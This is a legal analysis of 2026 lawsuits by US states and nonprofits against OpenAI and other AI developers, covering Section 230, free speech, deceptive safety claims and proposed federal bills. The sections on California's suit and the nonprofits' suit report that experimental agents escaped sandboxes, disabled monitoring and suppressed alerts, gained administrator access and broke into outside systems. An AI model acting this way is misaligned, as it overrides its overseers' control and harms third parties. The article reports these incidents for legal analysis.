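Section 230 has been one of the main defences of social media companies, but it will probably help OpenAI much less. The 1996 law protects an online service from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". A content provider is anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. OpenAI probably fits that definition because its model writes ChatGPT's answers, whereas TikTok hosts videos that its users provide.

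Ryan Calo, a law professor, told the Daily Journal that the law does not apply "because OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT output" (*OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations*). OpenAI could reply that the model learned from other people's writing and responds to what users type. That argument may work when ChatGPT quotes a web page word for word, but it is hard to accept when ChatGPT composes a new reply to a teenager who has just described a plan to kill himself.

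A state that sues over OpenAI's advertising may not have to settle who wrote ChatGPT's answers. The closest precedent is *Ruling on Motion to Dismiss* (2026), issued on 13 May by the Iowa District Court for Polk County, where Iowa is now suing OpenAI. In that case, Iowa accused Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, of deceiving parents about its safety checks and of running an unfairly dangerous service. The judge let the deception claim continue because it concerned "the words published by Roblox itself". The same was true of the answers Roblox gave app stores to obtain a low age rating.

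This helps Iowa because the eight complaints also challenge the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app, as Bernard and Hendrix reported. In August 2024, the Polk County court let a claim about TikTok's 12+ rating proceed (*Ruling on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). TikTok's appeal to the Iowa Supreme Court concerned only jurisdiction, so the justices did not review the trial judge's decision on Section 230.

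The Roblox judge dismissed part of the unfairness claim. Section 230 barred the claims about insufficient content moderation, failure to keep content suitable for children and ways around the chat filter, because Roblox could fix those problems only by policing what users posted. The judge also dismissed the claim about generally addictive gameplay. Claims about weak age checks, poor parental controls and missing warnings survived, since Roblox might be able to fix those problems without interfering with users' content. OpenAI could seek similar dismissals, but a demand that it stop ChatGPT from writing instructions for self-harm concerns text its own system produces.

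The table shows rulings from courts in three of the eight states. All of them came before trial.

| Court | Date | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas circuit court | 15 May 2024 | Arkansas v. TikTok | The court has jurisdiction, and the state's Supreme Court declined to intervene in 2025 |
| Iowa District Court, Polk County | 26 August 2024 | Iowa v. TikTok | The case continues despite Section 230, but without a temporary injunction |
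| Nebraska District Court, Lancaster County | 10 January 2025 | Nebraska v. TikTok | The court has jurisdiction and the case continues |
| Iowa Supreme Court | 23 January 2026 | Iowa v. TikTok | Iowa courts have jurisdiction |
| Iowa District Court, Polk County | 13 May 2026 | Iowa v. Roblox | Section 230 bars some unfairness claims, and the rest of the case continues |

The Nebraska result comes from the Nebraska Attorney General's *TikTok Lawsuit Will Proceed in Lancaster County District Court*. Courts elsewhere have mostly ruled the same way. The Nevada Supreme Court rejected TikTok's Section 230 defense in November 2025, relying on *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed how fast a user was driving. Between February and May 2026, trial courts in Kentucky, Minnesota and Vermont refused to dismiss state suits against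 TikTok. The Minnesota judge rejected both the Section 230 and free speech defenses, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok* (2026). In Massachusetts, a trial judge let the state's consumer protection suit against Meta go ahead in October 2024, reasoning that it mainly concerned Meta's own statements and conduct.

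### Whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output

OpenAI's best constitutional argument is likely to be free speech. This is hard to combine with a Section 230 defence, because it treats ChatGPT's answers as OpenAI's own speech, while Section 230 depends on someone else having provided them. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled against TikTok on this point, reasoning that Section 230 does not cover an algorithm's recommendations if they are the company's own expression.

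The best-known ruling on chatbot output is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself following conversations with one of its characters. According to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), the defendants compared the chats to conversations with video game characters, which the Supreme Court has treated as protected speech. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of the case.

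Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. *The Listener's First Amendment* points out that she tied this to the early stage of the case, so she did not rule that chatbot output can never be speech. She also let the company rely on its users' right to receive information, an argument OpenAI could make too. She treated Character.AI as a product for the claims about defective design and missing warnings.

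Free speech groups thought the ruling was wrong, and FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) supported an immediate appeal. But the case later settled, according to TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), so it produced no appellate decision. The critics have a good point about the chatbot's words, because a state that could freely punish a company for its chatbot's answers could also punish it for answers that explain abortion law or criticize the governor. People who use ChatGPT to learn about politics have an interest in receiving those answers even if no human wrote them.

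Later rulings have not settled the matter. In July 2026 a judge ruled on Google's motion to dismiss a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, who says its AI made false claims about him, but she left the new legal questions open (Claims Journal, 2026). In April 2026 a California court ordered OpenAI to cut off one user's access to ChatGPT for three weeks because another person feared that user. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) asked whether a court could do this to someone who was not a party to the case and could not defend their own speech rights. An order restricting ChatGPT across a state would raise the same question for millions of people.

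Even if chatbot output is speech, the First Amendment may not protect all of it. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), which involved a man who had urged strangers online to kill themselves, Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld a ban on assisting it. By that reasoning, a state would probably have a stronger case against ChatGPT for explaining a method to a suicidal person than for making bleak or sympathetic remarks. States also have more freedom to keep sexual material from minors than from adults. Dangerous medical advice may be harder to penalize. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled for the publisher of a mushroom guide after two readers picked poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants.

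### False statements about the product

The states can punish OpenAI for lying about ChatGPT even if the chatbot's output is protected speech. The Supreme Court held in *Central Hudson* (1980) that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. For example, a judge can decide whether OpenAI falsely told parents that a safeguard worked, without ruling on whether ChatGPT's output is speech. ChatGPT's transcripts would then serve as evidence about the product.

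The boundary of commercial speech is less clear than this suggests. A page that tells parents how to set up an account is commercial, but Sam Altman's interviews and essays about how society should manage AI are harder to classify. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court ruled 4 to 3 that Nike's public defense of its factory conditions was commercial speech. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case without settling the question. The states would be wise to build their cases on app store listings, help pages and advertisements, and to use Altman's broader remarks mainly as evidence of what OpenAI knew.

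OpenAI may also object to an order to publish warnings. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can require factual, uncontroversial disclosures that are reasonably related to preventing deception. A notice that safeguards can weaken in long conversations would probably qualify, since OpenAI has published the same fact, but a notice that ChatGPT damages critical thinking probably would not. In the Roblox case, the Iowa judge cited *Zauderer* but found it too early to rule on any free speech defense.

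### Puffery and materiality

OpenAI will probably argue that phrases such as "core to our mission" are puffery. In the Roblox case, the Iowa District Court for Polk County ruled that some of Roblox's general descriptions of safety could not create liability on their own. But it let the state pursue Roblox's claim of a "safety review of every uploaded image, audio, and video file", because that claim is verifiable. The ruling is a useful guide, although the court was applying Section 230.

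General safety slogans could be slightly riskier for OpenAI than for Roblox. The judge took the distinction from a case about the dating app Grindr, where a federal appeals court treated a promise of a "safe and secure environment" as a description of how Grindr moderated its users' content. OpenAI can't easily use that reasoning because its slogans describe its own model, so it would have to show that they are too vague to mislead anyone.

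Some of the allegations could also fail on materiality. Bernard and Hendrix reported that the complaints treat OpenAI's largely abandoned non-profit status as part of a "façade of safety". A few subscribers may have chosen ChatGPT because a charity controlled it, but a state would need evidence, such as a survey, that this mattered to ordinary buyers. Materiality is easier to show for an age rating, because app stores display it to parents when they are deciding whether to allow an app.

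### Disclaimers and terms of use

OpenAI has already won a case partly because of its disclaimers. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from a gun rights group, and Walters sued for defamation. On 19 May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI before trial. According to ABA Journal, the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and worked out within about an hour and a half that the claim was false. He never published it.

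The journalist in *Walters* was summarizing a lawsuit and could check the facts, but a parent usually cannot see what ChatGPT tells a child. *Walters* was also about whether a reader would believe one answer, whereas the states mainly challenge what OpenAI told the public about the whole product. A general warning about errors does not correct a specific claim about protections for teenagers, though it would be a better answer to the allegation that OpenAI called ChatGPT "trustworthy and reliable".

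The terms of use are likely to help OpenAI even less. When Adam Raine's parents sued over his suicide, OpenAI cited terms that forbid minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to use it for self-harm. Against a state, the company would have to show that consumers read and understood such terms. A clause requiring users to arbitrate disputes would not bind an attorney general who never agreed to it. The Supreme Court reached that conclusion about a federal agency in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002).

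### Free users as consumers

OpenAI may argue that most of its users are not consumers because they pay nothing. Roblox, which is also free to use, made this argument in Iowa and lost. The Iowa District Court for Polk County noted that the state's consumer protection law covers "merchandise", including services, and that the definition of merchandise does not mention payment. Roblox also sells an in-game currency and makes money from users' data. The judge thought that exempting free products would open a large loophole in the law.

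The ruling makes Iowa's case against OpenAI easier, though one trial judge's decision does not bind other judges. Kansas may have a harder case because its act covers a "consumer transaction", which means a disposition of goods or services "for value", or an attempt to solicit one. Kansas could argue that users give value in the form of their data, an argument an Indiana appeals court accepted in a TikTok case. It could also argue that the free version of ChatGPT is used to solicit people to buy the paid one.

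### Causation and users' earlier crises

OpenAI has set out its causation defense most fully in the Raine case. In November 2025 it told a California court that Adam Raine's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It said he had told the chatbot about risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that he had had for several years before using it. This could be a strong defense to a wrongful death claim, because a jury would have to separate ChatGPT's effect from other influences in a teenager's life.

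OpenAI made a related argument when it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It said that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In another suit over the same attack, it said it could not have known what the gunman planned, as reported in Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The product argument matters little in the eight states because their consumer protection acts also cover services.

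A user's earlier crises are no defence to a claim that OpenAI lied to parents about safeguards, and they could even help a state. The FTC said in its 1983 policy statement that when a seller aims a practice at a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the agency considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the practice. OpenAI has published estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, so it can't say that it expected only healthy users.

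Causation still matters for Arkansas's claim for damages, for the injury test in Iowa's unfairness claim and for the size of any penalty.

### Safeguards added since

OpenAI will probably argue that parental controls and ChatGPT for Teens leave a court with nothing to order. Under *United States v. W.T. Grant* (1953), a company that has stopped its unlawful conduct can still face an injunction if there is a real danger it will start again. OpenAI could reduce that danger by signing a binding promise to keep the safeguards. A voluntary policy would be less convincing because OpenAI could drop it if a competitor released a less restrictive chatbot.

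OpenAI has used a similar defense for its agents. When California sued in November over the Hugging Face break-in, a spokesperson listed technical reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying misbehaving agents, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The spokesperson also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. That may be a fair complaint about California's choice of defendant, but it is awkward in a deception case, because if every lab knew of the problem, OpenAI knew too, and a state could ask why it did not tell its customers.

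### From the safest claim to the most exposed

The states' safest claims are those about specific false statements. These claims concern OpenAI's own words, so Section 230 should not apply, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. A state can usually obtain an order without showing that any user relied on the statement or was harmed. The Polk County court has twice refused to dismiss such claims. The main risk for the states is that OpenAI could show that a statement was true when the company published it, or that it promised less than parents assumed.

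Claims about omissions come next, and they also avoid most of the argument about ChatGPT's output because the state objects to what OpenAI failed to tell people. But the states must identify a fact that OpenAI knew and consumers did not, which is harder because OpenAI has published many of its own failures. Arizona, Iowa and Kansas must also prove intent or wilfulness. A remedy is harder too, because a court that orders a warning must choose wording that is factual and not misleading.

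The states' unfair design claims are even riskier. Iowa lost part of its design claim against Roblox under Section 230. That law would probably protect OpenAI less than it protected Roblox, but the First Amendment could protect OpenAI more. OpenAI has to change ChatGPT's answers to make it less agreeable, whereas a social media company can change its notifications without changing what anyone says. A judge may therefore see an order to make ChatGPT less agreeable as control over speech. Orders to limit session length or tighten age checks would be easier to defend. The states also have to prove injury and causation, and three of them have no general ban on unfair practices.

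Orders on model development are the most vulnerable to legal challenge. A state must first win a claim, and because OpenAI's internal tests have little connection to consumers, the company can contest both jurisdiction and how far the statute reaches. None of the rulings against TikTok or Roblox comes close to such an order.

The nearest parallel is Florida's September request for a temporary halt to development. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the order would allow new models with independent guardrails but keep minors off ChatGPT. Iowa's case against TikTok suggests that such an order could be hard to win. Iowa asked only that TikTok stop making certain statements about its content and age ratings while the case continued, and the judge refused because the state had not shown irreparable harm.

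## Suits and bills that followed (October to December 2026)

Within five weeks of the eight states suing OpenAI, Texas and California had also sued the company, and four nonprofit groups had asked a court to block model development at five companies. Texas, like the eight states, mainly objected to a product that people use, while California and the nonprofits objected to experiments that no customer took part in.

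### Texas v. OpenAI and Altman

On 23 October 2026 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued several OpenAI companies and Sam Altman in Collin County district court. The petition has only two counts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). One is under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act of 1973 and the other is under the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act, a 2023 law that gives parents tools to control how online services treat their children.

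Florida's June suit combined consumer protection claims with product liability and tort claims, as State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* noted. Texas left out the tort claims, so it can win without proving that ChatGPT caused anyone's death. Both complaints attribute OpenAI's rise to "a web of deceit and the exploitation of users", in a passage that Texas copied mainly by changing "Floridians" to "Texans". Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Sued by Florida AG Over Alleged Exploitation of ChatGPT Users* quoted the Florida version.

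The Texas act bans false, misleading and deceptive practices but has no general ban on unfair ones. This is probably why Paxton pairs most of his complaints about how ChatGPT works with an allegation of false representation. He alleges that it "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability" and that it promotes self-harm while falsely representing its safety. A judge who found ChatGPT unreliable could still rule for OpenAI if the company had never claimed it was reliable. Failing to disclose a problem is harder to punish than a false claim, because the act treats it as deceptive only when a seller withholds known information to draw a consumer into a transaction.

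The SCOPE Act count may face an earlier obstacle because the act may not cover ChatGPT. The legislature wrote it for services where users interact with one another, create profiles and post content. Most ChatGPT conversations are private, so Texas may have to rely on features such as group chats to show that the act applies. A federal judge also blocked parts of the act on free speech grounds in 2024 and 2025. Texas alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no age checks "whatsoever" and that the paid version asks for an age without verifying it. OpenAI can respond that it estimates users' ages, as it can in the West Virginia suit.

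In its suit, Texas describes deaths that other plaintiffs have already sued over, including those in two mass shootings outside the state. It also cites the death of Sam Nelson, whom it calls a Texas teenager. He died in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly told him he could safely combine kratom and Xanax. Iowa also cites a young man's overdose in California, and he appears to be the same person. If so, Texas may have to show how Nelson's use of ChatGPT was connected with Texas.

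Paxton wants disgorgement, legal fees and up to $10,000 for each violation of the Deceptive Trade Practices Act. He also wants an order to stop ChatGPT from giving tips on suicide, eating disorders and violence, according to *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026). He goes much further in asking that OpenAI be required to bar minors in Texas from ChatGPT and be prohibited from releasing a new model there until "an independent third-party evaluator, approved by the Court" has approved it.

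Requiring the evaluator's approval would turn the Texas act into a licensing law for one company. Texas's request is more closely tied to consumers than Arkansas's and Iowa's limits on testing, because Texas wants to control what reaches people in the state. But the request sets no standard for approval beyond a review of "safety guardrails", so OpenAI could not tell in advance what would pass. If ChatGPT's answers count as speech, OpenAI could also call the requirement a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before anyone has shown it to be unlawful, which courts rarely allow.

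The ban on minors is easier to write but hard to defend as a remedy for false advertising. It would shut out teenagers who use ChatGPT for homework, and OpenAI would have to check adults' ages to enforce it. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. That ruling could help OpenAI if it can persuade a court that ChatGPT's output deserves similar First Amendment protection.

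A spokesperson for OpenAI told Smalley that the company works with experts to improve ChatGPT and wants policies for the whole industry, a reply similar to the one it had given the eight states. Paxton's choice of defendant has also attracted attention because he was running for the U.S. Senate with heavy support from Elon Musk, whose chatbot Grok competes with ChatGPT (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). California was investigating sexual deepfakes made with Grok, while Texas had taken no action against Musk. Paxton has sued or settled with several other technology companies, including Meta and Roblox, so the suit is consistent with his record as well as with Musk's interests. A judge would be unlikely to dismiss the suit because of Paxton's motives.

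### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, and its main business, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court. The case concerns the July break-in at Hugging Face and the tests that led to it, not what ChatGPT says to teenagers. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that this appears to be the first state suit specifically over that incident.

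Bonta brought claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and for public nuisance. The UCL dates from 1933 and bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. It protects consumers as well as competitors. To prove a practice fraudulent under *Committee on Children's Television v. General Foods* (1983), the state must show only that members of the public are likely to be deceived.

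It is not obvious how a company can deceive consumers about a model it has never sold them. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* builds the argument from OpenAI's descriptions of its own working methods. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured users and the public that it kept safeguards in place throughout development, monitored its models closely and tested them in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, strong enough to hold them. He says that these assurances misled customers because OpenAI:

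- deliberately left out or removed its usual protections during experiments;
- ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped;
- learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later;
- broke its own internal policies.

California law is unusually receptive to suits over what a company says about its internal practices. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the state's Supreme Court let buyers sue over locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A.", even though the locks worked as well as American ones. The court accepted that buyers may care how a product is made. *Kasky v. Nike* also concerned statements about production, specifically the treatment of factory workers. By the same reasoning, a business might pay for ChatGPT partly because it believes OpenAI keeps its experiments under control.

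Bonta alleges that swarms of experimental agents compromised OpenAI's infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. A business that stores confidential files with OpenAI would want to know about that, though Bonta would need to show that those systems held customers' data or could affect the service.

The deception claim still has gaps. Few ordinary subscribers read technical reports on model testing, so California needs statements that reached customers, or at least business customers. OpenAI can argue that it described its precautions without promising they would never fail. It can also explain that developers sometimes remove safeguards to find out what a model can do. That explanation is reasonable for research, but it is hard to reconcile with any assurance that safeguards apply throughout development. An internal warning from June about escaped agents, followed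 by a public statement that testing was secure, would be much better evidence of deception than the break-in itself.

OpenAI has since disclosed several failures. According to Boone, the company reported in early October that agents deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta uses both disclosures against the company. The disclosures can't correct what OpenAI told people before July, but they make it harder to argue that the public is still uninformed.

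The nuisance claim covers people who never bought anything from OpenAI, such as the owners of hacked systems. Consumer law gives these people little protection. The California Attorney General's Office's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), argued that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

To win the nuisance claim, Bonta must show a danger to the public that goes beyond one victim. He alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that most of the cases the company had identified were of low severity, with limited or no impact. The count does not measure severity, since it might include both an agent that opened a forbidden web page and one that broke into a health database. Bonta also warned at a press conference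 that agents could hack the power grid, hospitals and banks. A court can act against a threatened nuisance, but it would need evidence that OpenAI's current tests still pose the threat.

The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated with the investigation. Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, and in the complaint it accuses the company of answering with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI says it has been transparent and responsive. California got less than it wanted from the subpoena, but it can now seek the same files through discovery in the suit.

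Bonta wants a judge to abate the nuisance, which means removing the danger, and to order OpenAI to change its practices. He also wants civil penalties and the profits from the practices he calls unlawful. A 2023 state law, AB 1366, lets the attorney general seek such profits under the UCL. Those profits would be hard to calculate because an experimental model earns nothing until the company sells it or something built from it.

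The UCL allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The maximum would be $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation, or $250 million if it counted one violation for each of 100,000 customers who saw a false assurance.

Bonta has some advantages over the eight attorneys general. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so it cannot argue that a California court lacks jurisdiction over it, as it might argue in Iowa against the count on testing. The First Amendment should also matter less, since breaking into a server is not speech. OpenAI objects that California singled it out, but four days earlier four nonprofits had sued OpenAI and four other developers.

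### Four nonprofits against five developers

Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco on 12 November: the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative, Public Citizen and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* described the suit as an attempt to block the five developers' work on AI models. One of the nonprofits' lawyers is Matthew Platkin, who was New Jersey's attorney general until January 2026.

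The nonprofits' only legal claim is under the UCL, but it has little to do with false advertising. They say the companies described the danger of AI accurately and carried on, whereas the eight states say OpenAI hid it. As evidence, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites the estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". It also cites a November filing in which Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

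Telling people the truth is not deception, so the nonprofits need another part of the UCL. The law's ban on "unlawful" practices lets a plaintiff treat a violation of almost any other law as unfair competition and sue over it. If the maker of the magnetic tiles broke a federal toy safety rule, a parent in California who had paid for them could sue over that violation under the UCL, even if the rule itself gave parents no right to sue. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), California's Supreme Court allowed a UCL claim based on a federal banking law after Congress had removed customers' right to sue under that law.

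The nonprofits say AI systems are "already autonomously breaking the law". Their examples include an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorized access to an Australian government health database, and a false report to the Philadelphia police, which they attribute to an Anthropic model.

California's computer crime law is an obvious choice to borrow for break-ins. Bot Mutiny reports that another nonprofit has already sued OpenAI under it over Hugging Face, and that OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. But the law applies to someone who "knowingly" enters a system without permission, and the companies can say that nobody told the agents to break in. The nonprofits could answer that a company that keeps running such tests after many escapes knows what will happen. Still, knowing that some agent will escape may not satisfy a criminal statute if the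 company did not know which system the agent would enter.

Before a court reaches any of this, the groups must show they are entitled to sue. Until 2004, anyone could bring a UCL case on behalf of the public. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the unfair competition. An attorney general can sue without such a loss.

An advocacy group can meet the requirement by showing what it spent. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a doctors' association could sue because it had diverted staff time, which it estimated at 200 to 250 hours, to counter an insurer's policy. Time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count. The Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, might point to work it dropped to deal with escaped agents. The Alliance for Secure AI exists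 to work on AI risk, so the companies could argue that it would have spent the money anyway. They could also demand that the groups trace some of the spending to each company's conduct rather than to AI in general.

The request for a freeze is the most ambitious use of a consumer law in any of these cases. The UCL allows a judge to issue whatever orders "may be necessary" to prevent an unlawful practice. In the nonprofits' examples, that practice is unauthorized access and similar misconduct by agents. A judge could order stronger sandboxes, constant human monitoring or a pause in one kind of test. To justify stopping development altogether, the groups would have to prove that nothing less would work. They argue that it wouldn't, because no reliable method of controlling these systems exists. The companies could respond with evidence that better containment has reduced the number of incidents,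 and the court might then have to decide whether that reduction is enough.

A judge could also decline to rule on the claim, because California courts sometimes refuse UCL claims that would require them to set complex economic policy. An appeals court did so in *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a dispute over how health plans share financial risk with doctors. Whether the country's largest developers may keep building AI models is a much bigger policy question. The companies would also point out that a freeze would leave developers in other countries free to continue.

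Unlike California, the nonprofits cannot obtain civil penalties, which the UCL reserves for public officials. They have asked only for an injunction, so the companies cannot offer a cash settlement in place of changes, apart from legal fees. But the groups could also spend years in court and end up with nothing.

### The four sets of suits compared

| Suits | Plaintiff | Main conduct attacked | Main order sought |
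|---|---|---|---|
| Eight states, 14 October | State attorneys general, each under their own state's law | False safety claims and harmful design of ChatGPT, plus failures to control agents | Safer design and honest statements, with limits on testing or development in three states |
| Texas, 23 October | State attorney general | False claims about safety and reliability, and weak protection of minors | No access for minors and no new models without a court-approved evaluator |
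| California, 16 November | State attorney general | Tests of experimental models, and false assurances about them | Changed testing practices and abatement of the danger |
| Nonprofits, 12 November | Four private groups | Development of models that the companies allegedly cannot control | A halt to development at five companies |

California's order would be easier to connect with its legal claims than the limits on testing that Arkansas, Idaho and Iowa want, because a state that proves nuisance can ask a judge to remove the source of the danger, not just to correct a statement. Texas's deception claims resemble ones that have survived motions to dismiss in Iowa, but its requests for an evaluator and a ban on minors go far beyond correcting what OpenAI told people.

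Only the nonprofits' suit addresses OpenAI's objection to rules for a single company. Bot Mutiny cites a BBC report that Anthropic, Meta and Google have also said their models carried out similar attacks. But suing five companies makes the case harder to prove, because a court would have to examine each company's tests and safeguards. The nonprofits also lack an attorney general's power to demand documents before filing.

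News reports up to early December mention no further state suits against OpenAI after California's, and no settlements in any of these cases. The Federal Trade Commission, whose orders apply nationwide, has begun its own inquiry. On 14 October, the day the eight states sued, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents on safety incidents, according to an Axios report cited by Bot Mutiny.

### Three federal proposals

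Members of Congress had also put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so state consumer protection suits would probably continue.

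Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would leave states the most room to act. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so OpenAI would have little basis for arguing that a state order conflicted with a federal rule. If the results of a federal evaluation became public, they could help an attorney general prove that a safety claim was false.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. Texas is asking a judge in Collin County for a similar requirement, but only for OpenAI and only for releases in Texas. If the MONITOR Act passed, OpenAI could cite federal approval as evidence that a model was safe, but approval would not necessarily defeat a state's case. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a patient sue a drug company for inadequate warnings even though federal regulators had approved the label. A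 state would find it harder to defend an order to withdraw a federally approved model than an order to stop misdescribing it.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position could rely on a law written for its situation, and states would have less reason to stretch consumer law to cover such attacks. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, which is closer to what the nonprofits want than anything a court has ordered. States would still have to pursue false claims made to parents.

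Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and none of the three proposals is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will lapse.
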